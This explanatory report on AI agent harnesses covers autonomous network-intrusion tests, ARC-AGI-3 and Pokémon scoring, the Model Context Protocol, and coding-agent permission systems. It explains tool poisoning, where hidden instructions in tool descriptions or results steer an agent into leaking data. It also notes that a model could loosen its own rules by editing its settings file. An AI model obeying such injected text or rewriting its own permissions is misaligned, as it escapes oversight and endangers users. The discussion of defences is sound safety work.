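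Several conditions made the test easier than a real intrusion. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results don't describe what users of the public versions can do. The range had automated controls but no security team watching and responding, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though no login details. Other conditions may have made the test harder. The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most corporate ones, which left less to search but also fewer ways in.

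GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are less conclusive than the other models' successes because, as the institute notes, Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Sonnet 3.5's failure in the shell is open to the same doubt.

Scores on Zero Energy and on Singer and colleagues' networks can't be compared directly. Singer and colleagues placed known weaknesses along routes that a program had checked, and counted a single asset as success. The institute planted no route and let the models work for much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so all 12 runs would have failed under the Incalmo test's 75-minute limit.

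## Pokémon and ARC-AGI-3: game scores with and without helper tools

In 2025, developers livestreamed language models playing early Pokémon games, in which the player explores, trains creatures and collects eight badges. Anthropic's Claude played *Pokémon Red*, and Google's Gemini played the nearly identical *Pokémon Blue*. Gemini's harness in particular included help designed for Pokémon. The organizers of ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, tried to exclude such help from their official scores, and AI developers have disagreed about which kinds of help should be excluded.

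### Two Pokémon harnesses

Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Pokémon harness only briefly when it announced the model in February 2025. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, gives more detail about the harness that the developer Joel Zhang built for Gemini.

| | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| What the model received | Images of the screen | Selected values from the game's memory, combined with a screenshot |
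| Actions | Pressing buttons and navigating around the screen | Actions that the harness translates into button presses |
| Memory | "Basic memory" | Summaries of earlier play and a list of goals |
| Helper agents | None mentioned | A critic, a path-finder and a boulder-puzzle strategist |

Gemini's three helpers are copies of Gemini with their own prompts. Every 25 turns, the critic reads the same context as the main model and points out errors such as hallucinations. The main model can call the other two as needed. Its prompt tells it to explore and, according to the passage reprinted in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), includes a few general tips for playing.

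The boulder puzzles show what such help replaces. In Victory Road, a cave near the end of the game, the player has to push boulders onto switches. Here is an invented example, with walls (#), the player (P), a boulder (B) and a switch (S):

```
#######
#..B.S#
#.P...#
#######
```

The solution is up, right, right. The player can push a boulder but not pull it, so pushing this one two squares to the left would leave it stuck in the corner.

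A model that sees only a screenshot must find the boulder and the switch, work out which squares are walls, and plan the moves. A text map like this one already shows the objects and walls, so the model only has to plan. If it could also call a search program that tried every sequence of pushes, it would not have to plan either. Gemini's strategist is a copy of Gemini that has to simulate the moves itself, so its success is evidence that Gemini can plan the pushes once a person has recognized that these puzzles need special treatment and written a prompt for them.

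Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned three badges, while Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the game with more information and more helpers. Even if both had finished, their finishing times would not be a fair comparison of the models. Hours of play also depend on how quickly a model responds and how often the harness calls its helpers. Action counts aren't comparable either, because one navigation command can replace many button presses. Google's report includes a fairer comparison of different Gemini models in the same harness, where the choice of model strongly affected progress.

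Later models have needed less help. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Pokémon Red*, with a harness that provided only vision. But guides to these games are widely available online, so a model may already know where to go. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem by using games that nobody has played before.

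### How ARC-AGI-3 works

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games that the ARC Prize Foundation's studio made for the test. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting, then use them in a series of increasingly difficult levels. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't matter.

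Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for a competition.

The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If people need h actions and the model needs a, the level score is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

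A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. (The paper's formula squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115% as the maximum.) Thinking and internal tool calls don't count as actions.

Later levels have more weight. If a game has n levels and the model completes the first k, its score for the game is

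E = min(1 + … + k, 1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + … + n)

where uncompleted levels score 0. The first term stops a model from making up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on others. Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 20 actions each. A model completes levels 1, 2 and 4 in 20 actions and level 3 in 40, but fails level 5. It scores (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 4) / 15, or 52%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

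To save money, the foundation stops a run when the model has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible because the level would be worth at most 4% by then. But a model that runs out of actions on level 2 also loses its chance at the later levels, which count more toward the score.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of about ten testers completed each one. An average person would score well below 100%; OpenAI estimates from the published game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

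### The rule against task-specific help

For the official ranking at launch, every model received the same short prompt, an instruction to play a game and try to win. The model had no tools apart from the game's own actions, and its replies stayed in the conversation. The foundation calls this testing without a harness, though the prompt and the loop are themselves a minimal harness. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in March 2026, at 0.5%. Harnesses built for the test went on a separate community ranking, where teams report their own scores.

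The foundation wanted to exclude two kinds of help. The first is knowledge of particular games. To show how much this can raise scores, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. The second is strategy for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, which could raise scores without making the model better at anything else.

The paper's evidence comes from harnesses that hired researchers built around three of the public games. The foundation then tested these harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but the score stayed at 0.0% on another game, BP35.

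The harness apparently carried over completely to TR87, which was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with, but not at all to another unfamiliar game. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that success on games the designers know does not carry over to new ones. The result does support the paper's other point, that the model could read the grid well enough to win at least some games.

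Reading the grid may still have been a large part of the difficulty. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five public games using short strings of text instead of grids, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test at launch, cleared every level. But the rebuilt games were only rough equivalents, and some of the original puzzles depend on spatial reasoning that text can't reproduce.

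### What two memory settings changed

Karten's *Continual Harness* reports that the best verified score by June 30 was still only 1.5%, by Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. OpenAI examined Sol's runs and found two problems with how the official harness handled memory.

OpenAI's models reason privately before they respond, and the harness discarded this reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the private reasoning and to summarize long conversations (called compaction) instead of deleting old messages. Sol's score on the public games rose to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as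 many output tokens. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had solved any level beyond the first in the official harness.

Neither setting gives the model any information about the games. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products and trains its models to work with them, so the gain clearly comes from eliciting ability the model already had.

Schema, a harness designed for the benchmark, raised the score much further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported 95.4% for Sol in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Voyager and the Factorio agents also write code to play, but Schema's programs are models of the game itself. The score is somewhat inflated because the team reran any game below 80% with more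 reasoning and kept the better result. They also used only the public games, so the score doesn't show how Schema would do on hidden ones.

### Two official scores for each model

The foundation now publishes results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer designed, such as retained reasoning and compaction. Neither harness lets the model run code.

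ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly matters with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The maximum-effort run cost about $17,000 with the adapter, compared with $26,000 with the Standard harness. Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

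OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 99.9% as the model's ARC-AGI-3 score. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%. Even 62.7% is a large gain over the 0.5% at launch less than a year earlier, and it came from better models, because the official setup remained minimal.

The results of December 4, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports them, have the same pattern:

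| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon score about 20 points apart with the Standard harness but less than three points apart with the adapter. Scores with the adapter are close to the maximum, so they are no longer much use for judging which model is better.

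### Should a general test allow a harness?

The foundation argues that a test of general intelligence should measure how a system deals with problems nobody prepared it for. If people who know the test write strategies into a harness, the score partly measures those people's intelligence. The human testers received no coaching and had no outside tools. A minimal harness also tests every company's models under the same conditions, and the foundation believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games with this kind of harness. Fable 5.2 has already scored 81.2% with one.

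OpenAI replies that tests rarely measure a model in isolation, because every test involves choices about prompts, memory and settings. A harness that discards a model's reasoning is one such choice, and it differs from how people use the model. The comparison with humans supports OpenAI, because a person playing these games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, and taking that memory away from a model makes the conditions less equal. OpenAI has a commercial interest in high scores, but the foundation's own tests on hidden games confirmed that the settings affect scores.

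The two arguments are mostly about different kinds of help. The objection to game-specific strategies applies to a path-finder for Pokémon or a prompt about boulder puzzles, but not to retained reasoning, which would be useful in almost any long task. Tools for running code are harder to classify. When the foundation tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets it run its own programs, the model wrote maze solvers and combat planners for individual games. No person supplied these strategies, but the human testers couldn't run code, so the foundation treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

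Banning harnesses doesn't keep all task-specific help out of the scores, because developers can still train a model on similar games. The foundation suspects something like this happened with its earlier benchmarks, deliberately or not. Gemini 3, for example, used the tests' usual code for colors in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned it.

Techniques from a harness can also become part of the model. The foundation expects the best general ideas from outside harnesses to be built into commercial models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and which OpenAI later built into o1.

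### Harnesses tested on hidden games

Testing a harness on games its designers have never seen rules out memorized solutions. The ARC Prize competition does this with 55 private games and gives entries no internet access. Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.6%. Its entry at the competition's halfway stage used "a small open-source LLM" that played by writing and running Python, much as in the Duke harness.

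*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another competition system, which scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard. Its agents test ideas about the rules by trying a few actions at a time. They keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code, which remain available when the context window fills up. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many design and training choices.

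These scores are close to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% in the Standard harness, even though the competition systems used much smaller models. The comparison is rough because the sets of games differ, but it suggests that a purpose-built harness can make up for a large difference between models, as Incalmo did in simulated networks.

A high score on hidden games shows that a model and its harness can together learn new games of this kind. To find out how much the harness contributed, testers also need to run the same model on the same games without it, as the foundation did with the Provider Adapter. The harness may still suit only turn-based puzzles on a colored grid. Testing it unchanged on a different kind of task would show whether it is more general.

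## The Model Context Protocol: adding tools to an agent

Most of the harnesses described so far use tools that their developers wrote or chose in advance. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in November 2024, is a common format for connecting agents to outside software. Before it, a company with several agents and several data sources often had to write a separate connector for each pairing. Now the owner of a data source writes one program, and any agent that supports the format can use it, even if the agent's builders have never seen the tools it provides.

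Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the foundation, which is a fund under the Linux Foundation. The current version of the protocol, 2026-07-28, is named after its release date.

### How an agent and a server communicate

A server is a program that offers tools, and it can run on the user's computer or elsewhere. According to the Model Context Protocol architecture page, the harness creates a separate client for each server to exchange messages with it.

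Suppose the warehouse agent from the first section connects to a delivery company's server. Its client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with its tool definitions. An invented one could look like this:

```
{"name": "track_parcel",
 "description": "Get the current location of a parcel.",
 "inputSchema": {"type": "object",
                 "properties": {"parcel_id": {"type": "string"}},
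                 "required": ["parcel_id"]}}
```

The harness shows this definition to the model alongside its own tools. When the model calls the tool, the client sends a request like the following, which leaves out some data about the client:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "track_parcel",
            "arguments": {"parcel_id": "PX-4471"}}}
```

The server looks up the parcel and replies:

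```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2,
 "result": {"resultType": "complete", "isError": false,
            "content": [{"type": "text",
                         "text": "Out for delivery, due 14:30"}]}}
```

The harness adds the text to the conversation, like any other tool result. If the model made a mistake it can correct, such as giving a date in the past, the server explains the problem in the result and sets `isError` to true. The specification, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), recommends that harnesses show the model these errors so it can try again.

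Until July 2026, a client opened every connection by sending an `initialize` request with its version and abilities, and a remote server could reply with a session number that all later requests had to include. The protocol's current version drops this exchange. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, each request now carries the client's details, and a client that wants to know a server's abilities in advance can send an optional `server/discover` request. Any copy of a server can therefore answer any request. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, can return an identifier, which the model must copy correctly into its next call.

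Servers can offer tools, resources and prompts, which *MCP Protocol Fundamentals* (2026) distinguishes by who controls them. The model decides when to call a tool. The application decides when to load a resource, which is data such as a file or database record. The user chooses a prompt, which is a reusable template for a request. The delivery company could offer parcel tracking as a tool, its price list as a resource, and "Complain about a late parcel" as a prompt.

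The protocol does not specify how a harness presents any of this to the model. Two harnesses connected to the same server can give the model different amounts of information, so the same model may score differently in each.

### What each added tool costs

A tool definition takes up context even if the model never uses the tool. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives approximate figures for five common servers. The last column divides the tokens by the number of tools:

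| Server | Tools | Tokens for definitions | Tokens per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 35 | 26,000 | 740 |
| Slack | 11 | 21,000 | 1,900 |
| Sentry | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Grafana | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Splunk | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 58 | 55,000 | 950 |

The number of tools is a poor guide to how many tokens they use, since a Slack tool takes more than twice as many as a GitHub tool. Anthropic has seen tool definitions take up 134,000 tokens in its own work. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that every tool a team adds to a shared catalogue uses tokens for every agent that loads it, including agents doing unrelated work.

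Larger catalogues also lead to more mistakes. Anthropic reports that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`.

### Writing better tools

The simplest way to reduce these problems is to offer fewer and clearer tools. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* warns against turning every function of an existing program into a tool. A `list_contacts` tool makes the model read the whole address book, while `search_contacts` returns only the relevant entries. A single `schedule_event` tool that finds a free time and books it can replace three tools that list users, list events and create an event. Incalmo similarly combines low-level operations into high-level tasks for network intrusions.

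Anthropic also recommends:

- Describing a tool as one would to a new colleague, including any special terms or formats.
- Choosing specific argument names, such as `user_id` instead of `user`.
- Starting related names with the same prefix, such as `asana_search` and `asana_projects_search`.
- Returning readable names instead of long codes, and offering a short form of each result. In one example, the short form took 72 tokens and the full form 206.
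- Writing error messages that explain how to correct the call.

The best choice can depend on the model. For example, putting the service's name at the start or the end of a tool's name affected scores differently for different models. Anthropic therefore suggests testing tools on realistic tasks and keeping some tasks aside to check that the improvements carry over. Reading the transcripts can also reveal unexpected problems. When Anthropic launched web search, Claude needlessly added "2025" to its searches, which made the results worse until the company changed the tool's description.

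A tool definition can also include sample calls, which show the model how to format arguments. A schema can specify that a due date is text, but not whether to write it as "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". In Anthropic's internal tests, adding examples raised accuracy in handling complicated arguments from 72% to 90%. The examples didn't change what the tools could do, so this gain comes from elicitation, meaning better use of the model's existing abilities.

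### Searching for tools on demand

A harness can also hide most definitions until the model needs them. Anthropic's version works as follows:

1. The developer supplies every definition but marks most of them as deferred. Anthropic suggests keeping the three to five most-used tools visible.
2. The model initially sees only those tools and a search tool.
3. When the model needs something else, it searches for a word such as "github".
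4. The search tool compares this with the names and descriptions of the deferred tools, and the harness adds the full definitions of the matches to the context.
5. The model calls one of them in the usual way.

In Anthropic's example, more than 50 tools take up 72,000 tokens if the harness loads them all at the start. The search tool takes 500, and the few definitions it finds take about 3,000. The harness sends the definitions again each time it calls the model, so the difference grows with the length of the job. A job with ten tool calls needs 11 model calls, including the final reply. With search, it needs one more at the beginning. The definitions then add up to:

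- All loaded at the start: 11 × 72,000 = 792,000 tokens
- Found by search: 500 + 11 × 3,500 = 39,000 tokens

This is a 95% reduction. The cost may fall by less, because providers can store repeated text and process it more cheaply. But stored text still takes up space in the context window.

Search also improved accuracy in Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries. Claude Opus 4's score rose from 49% to 74%, and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. Opus 4.5 gained fewer points, but the failure rate fell by a similar proportion for both models, 49% for Opus 4 and 42% for Opus 4.5. Each model had the same tools with and without search, so the scores without search understated what the models could do with those tools.

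Search can miss a tool with a vague description. Anthropic gives the example of `query_db_orders`, described only as "Execute order query". The model also needs a cue that a useful tool might exist, so Anthropic recommends stating in the system prompt what kinds of tools it can search for. With fewer than about ten tools, the extra search step may not be worthwhile.

### Calling tools from code

Tool results can take up even more context than definitions. Suppose a manager asks which of 20 team members spent more than their travel budget. With ordinary tool calls, the model receives 50 to 100 expense items for each person and has to add them up. Anthropic's alternative is to let the model write a program, which in simplified form could be:

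```
for person in get_team_members("engineering"):
    expenses = get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3")
    budget = get_budget_by_level(person["level"])
    if sum(e["amount"] for e in expenses) > budget["travel_limit"]:
        print(person["name"])
```

The harness runs the program in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. Each time the program calls a tool, it pauses until the harness returns the result to it. The model receives only the names that the program prints at the end.

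On complex research tasks, this reduced Anthropic's average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose only a little, from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal information-retrieval test and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another benchmark. Part of such a gain can come from extending the model's abilities rather than eliciting ones it already has, because a program adds numbers more reliably than a model does.

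Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* combines this approach with a form of search. The harness presents each tool as a code file in a folder named after its server. The model looks through the folders and opens only the files it needs. This reduces token use from 150,000 to 2,000 in an example where the model copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive to the sales program Salesforce. With ordinary calls, the transcript passes through the model twice, once as a result and once as an argument, which can add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting.

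The 98.7% saving in that example is well above the 37% average, so it is a poor guide to typical savings. In a separate comparison by the research firm AIMultiple, using code reduced input tokens from 771,000 to 165,000. The model wrote 2.2 times as much output, which usually costs more per token, but the total still fell by 77%.

Code can keep private data away from the model, since a program can move email addresses between two services without printing them. But the model can't notice problems in data it never sees, so in the travel example it would not know if some expenses were in another currency. Anthropic advises against using code this way when the model needs to reason about all the intermediate results. Developers must also document what each tool returns, because the program has to read the results correctly.

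Willison (2025) writes in *Code execution with MCP* that he no longer uses the protocol with coding agents because command-line programs and code libraries do the same work more effectively.

### Skills that load when needed

A tool definition explains how to make a call, but a job may also require a procedure. Anthropic's Agent Skills, released in October 2025, package such procedures as written instructions. A skill in this sense is different from SayCan's trained movements and Voyager's saved functions, though it may include code. It has three layers, which load separately:

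1. The harness first shows the model only a name and a short description of when to use the skill.
2. If the skill seems relevant, the model reads the main instructions.
3. The model opens any additional files, such as scripts or templates, only when the instructions call for them.

The beginning of an invented skill could look like this:

```
---
name: late-parcels
description: Use when a customer reports a late parcel.
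---
1. Check the parcel with track_parcel.
2. If it is over three days late, read refunds.md.
```

A harness can therefore offer many skills while initially loading only their descriptions, but their benefits vary. In *SkVM*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) collected about 118,000 skills from two websites and tested a selection with eight models. Adding skills lowered scores on 15% of tasks and left them unchanged on another 17%, not counting tasks the models already completed perfectly. Scores fell on 7% of tasks for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25% for the much smaller Qwen3-30B.

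One skill for making slides recommends a JavaScript library. A small model, devstral-small, treated the library as a command-line program and kept running commands that didn't work. Without the skill, it used a familiar Python library and scored 95 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 100 with the skill.

The harness affected results about as much as the choice of model did. On a scheduling task, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100 with a skill in a minimal harness but 0 with the same skill in OpenCode, a coding harness that adds long tool documentation. The OpenCode run failed because one name in the output was badly formatted. The researchers also built a program that rewrites each skill for a particular model and harness, and they report that it raised task completion by an average of 15.3%.

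### EvoHarnessBench: adding tools in stages

Most tests give an agent a fixed set of tools, but agents in use keep acquiring new ones. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested how such additions affect an agent's performance on tasks it could already do. It drew 802 tasks from two benchmarks: EnterpriseOps-Gym, which covers office work such as managing calendars and email, and Agents' Last Exam, which covers varied jobs with specialist software. The 17 streams built from these tasks each add tools, instruction-based skills or helper agents in three to six stages.

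To build a stream, Ke and colleagues ranked the tools by how many tasks need them and released the most common first. A task enters at the first stage where all its tools are available. The calendar stream, for example, grows from 17 tools to 24 and then 28. By the last stage, on average, 89% of the available tools are irrelevant to a task. In the streams with helper agents, each helper has the tools for one area, such as email, and a lead agent with no tools has to delegate the work.

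At every stage, a new copy of the agent with no memory of earlier stages attempts the new tasks and all the previous ones. Let P(t, i) be its pass rate at stage t on the tasks introduced at stage i, and let nᵢ be the number of those tasks. With T stages, the change on earlier tasks, called backward transfer, is

BWT = Σ nᵢ · (P(T, i) − P(i, i)) / Σ nᵢ

where both sums run from i = 1 to T − 1. Suppose an agent solves 10 of 20 tasks when they first appear but only 8 of them with the final set of tools. Its backward transfer is −10 percentage points, a relative loss of 20%. The model and the tasks stay the same, so apart from chance variation, the larger set of tools must be responsible.

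The table shows the worst relative losses. It also compares GPT-5's overall pass rates when it had only what each task required and when it had everything released so far.

| What was added | Worst loss on earlier tasks | Pass rate on office tasks | Pass rate on Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 5.3% | 26.0% → 30.2% | 11.6% → 12.2% |
| Skills | 4.0% | 18.9% → 18.9% | 7.4% → 8.3% |
| Helper agents | 34.7% | 6.5% → 8.8% | 5.3% → 4.2% |

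The headline loss of 34.7% comes from the lead agent on Agents' Last Exam. It must be relative, because an agent that solves about 5% of tasks can't lose 34.7 percentage points. With so few successes, the loss is probably only one or two tasks per run. The paper's overview gives larger losses of 12.1%, 13.8% and 46.4%, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

For ordinary tools, the losses were small and the larger catalogue raised the overall pass rate, perhaps because the extra tools gave agents other ways to solve a task. But token use on the office tasks rose from 27.2 million to 75.8 million. These agents received the whole catalogue, so the results don't show whether letting them search for tools on demand would have reduced token use or the losses.

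Helper agents caused a different problem on the office tasks, where lead agents that failed at something they had previously solved had often stopped calling a helper they needed. They were less often distracted by the new helpers. With skills, the difficulty was getting models to use them at all. GPT-5 used almost none of the skills on offer at the final stage, even when all of them were relevant to its task. In that setting, GPT-5.5 in Codex used 82% of them and Claude Code used 15%. Testing skills with GPT-5 would therefore be a poor way to measure the quality of their instructions.

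Ke and colleagues also let some agents learn from practice tasks. The best memory system raised the pass rate on office tasks from 30.2% to 38.6% when the set of tools was growing, but most methods did not help on Agents' Last Exam. The benchmark only adds tools, whereas real servers also change and remove them, which could make stored lessons wrong.

### Who controls the available actions

When developers write all of an agent's tools, they decide what it can do. With the Model Context Protocol, a server's owner can add a tool at any time and notify connected clients. Unless the harness filters the new list, the agent gains an action that its developer never reviewed. Tests also become harder to repeat, because the tools may have changed since the first run.

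Developers can regain some control with an allow-list. The harness offers the model only the tools they have approved and rejects calls to any others. A company can also enforce the list outside the harness, at a gateway. In the current version of the protocol, web requests carry the tool's name in a header, so the gateway can block a call without reading the rest of the message. Servers can also limit access by listing only the tools that a particular user may use.

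A server's owner can change the code behind a tool, so approving the tool's name does not guarantee what it does. Two servers may both offer a tool called `search`, so the specification recommends distinguishing them, for example by prefixing each tool's name with an identifier for the server. It warns against relying on the server's self-reported name, because two servers can use the same one. Servers can also label their tools, for example to warn that one deletes data, but the specification requires harnesses to treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

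Tool descriptions create another risk because the model reads them in the same context as the user's request. A malicious description could include an instruction to send private data elsewhere, and the user might never see it. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. Tool results can also contain instructions, even when the server's owner is honest, because a tool may return an email or web page that contains text from anyone.

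The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that harnesses show the arguments before sending them. An allow-list limits the damage if the model follows a malicious instruction. For example, an agent can't leak data through a messaging tool that isn't on the list. Calling tools from code can also reduce the risk, because hidden instructions in a tool's result can't influence the model if the program never passes them on.

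## Coding agents: vendor tool suites against a single shell

The strongest models now repair nearly every bug in SWE-bench Verified using only a shell. Commercial coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex add a suite of tools, instructions for how to work, and checks on what the model may do. Both are native harnesses, meaning that each comes from the developer of the models it usually runs. In December 2026, researchers at Microsoft and several universities reported that Freehand, a harness with a single tool, had outscored both. Other teams have run the same model in different coding harnesses, and their results conflict on whether the choice of harness affects accuracy much.

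### What the products put around a model

Barbaste and colleagues compared how eleven coding harnesses handle the same jobs. mini-SWE-agent is at the small end of nearly every comparison, and the native harnesses are often at the large end:

| Part of the harness | mini-SWE-agent | Largest version found |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | One shell | Claude Code: 43 tools, some loaded only when needed |
| Memory | The full conversation, never shortened | Codex: notes that the agent keeps from one session to the next |
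| Safety | Limits on cost and number of steps | Codex: rules, a model that reviews approval requests, and a sandbox for three operating systems |
| Helper agents | None | Claude Code: helpers that can start helpers of their own |

Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI*, counts 22 tools and about 8,500 tokens of fixed instructions at the start of a Claude Code session, and 23 tools and 15,100 tokens for Codex. Such instructions can prescribe a workflow, such as exploring the project, making a plan, carrying it out and checking the result. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of the same harnesses three months apart and found rules about behavior moving from the prompt into configuration files, where the harness can enforce them.

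Both products also use compaction, summarizing older parts of the conversation as the context window fills up. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) lists a window of 272,000 tokens for Codex and one million for Claude Code. Compaction can remove something the model still needs. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) inspected 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Nanobot, a small general-purpose harness, and found that in 38 of them Nanobot replaced a tool's output with a compaction notice before the model had seen it. In one repair task, the model kept rereading short pieces of the source and did not start writing code until its 46th request.

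### One command, from request to result

Suppose a model has changed some code and now wants to run the project's tests and, if they pass, upload the changes. It produces this invented tool call:

```
{"name": "shell",
 "arguments": {"command": "npm test && git push"}}
```

The user has given the harness three rules. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), an allow rule lets an action run, an ask rule requires approval, and a deny rule blocks the action.

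```
allow  npm test
ask    git push
deny   rm -rf
```

Products differ in the details and the order, but the call could go through these steps:

1. The orchestrator checks that the `shell` tool exists and that its argument is text.
2. If the user has set up a hook, a program that the harness runs at a fixed point such as before each tool call, it runs now and can stop the call.
3. The harness splits the line into two commands and looks up each one. A cruder check would see that the line begins with `npm test` and let the upload through as well.
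4. Because `git push` needs approval, the whole call waits while the harness shows it to the user. Codex can have a second model review such requests.
5. If the answer is no, nothing runs. The harness returns the refusal as the tool's result, and the model has to try something else or stop.
6. If the answer is yes, the command runs in a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. Without network access, the upload fails even though the user approved it.
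7. The harness stops the command if it exceeds a time limit, shortens the output if it is too long, and returns it to the model.

The rules and the sandbox protect against different problems. An allow rule for `npm test` checks only the command's text, but the command runs whatever the project's test script contains, and the model may have just edited that script. If the script deletes files, only the sandbox can limit the damage. But a sandbox that allows uploads also allows ones the user doesn't want, and the approval prompt lets the user refuse those.

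A model could also try to loosen its own rules by editing the settings file. Some harnesses therefore treat such files as protected paths, which no tool may change without the user's approval.

### Freehand: fewer decisions in advance

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Freehand*, argue that most harnesses make too many decisions before the model has seen the task. They apply the "bitter lesson" of AI research, the view that knowledge built into a system helps at first but that general methods eventually outgrow it. Their harness has four parts:

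- A prompt of about 200 words, which describes the setup but prescribes no workflow.
- One tool, a shell, for which the model sets the time limit of each command.
- A conversation history that the model can edit, instead of automatic compaction.
- A meter that shows the model how much context, money and time it has used.

The *Freehand* paper reports tests on five kinds of work with models from three companies. Freehand beat the model's native harness (Codex, Claude Code or Google's Gemini CLI) in all 11 combinations of model and benchmark, by 5.1 points on average and at 49% lower cost. In a side-by-side rerun, the other harnesses took 17% to 62% longer. If the harnesses were equally good, Freehand would lead in all 11 combinations only once in 2,048 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Developers can still unintentionally favor their own harness, for example by improving it on similar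 tasks, so an independent test would be valuable.

Freehand also beat a harness that had only a shell but imposed a fixed workflow and fixed time limits. Its advantage over that harness must come from something other than having only a shell, such as the model's control over its time limits and history.

In *The harness that decides least wins*, Alfred and Bob (2026) show that a fixed time limit on commands can make a coding agent fail a task. They built two small harnesses and ran Claude Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on eight tasks, each model twice in each harness. The prescriptive harness stopped every command after 20 seconds, while the minimal one let the model choose the limit. The models passed every attempt at seven of the tasks in both harnesses. The eighth task required a build that takes 35 seconds, and the models passed one of four attempts in the prescriptive harness and all four in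 the minimal one. Alfred and Bob chose that task to expose the limit, so the test doesn't show how often such limits cause failures in ordinary work.

Freehand's savings come partly from sending less text. Codex sends 15,100 tokens of fixed instructions with each model call, while Freehand sends 350. Over a task with 30 calls, that comes to 453,000 tokens for Codex and about 10,000 for Freehand. The difference in cost is proportionally smaller because repeated text is billed at a lower rate.

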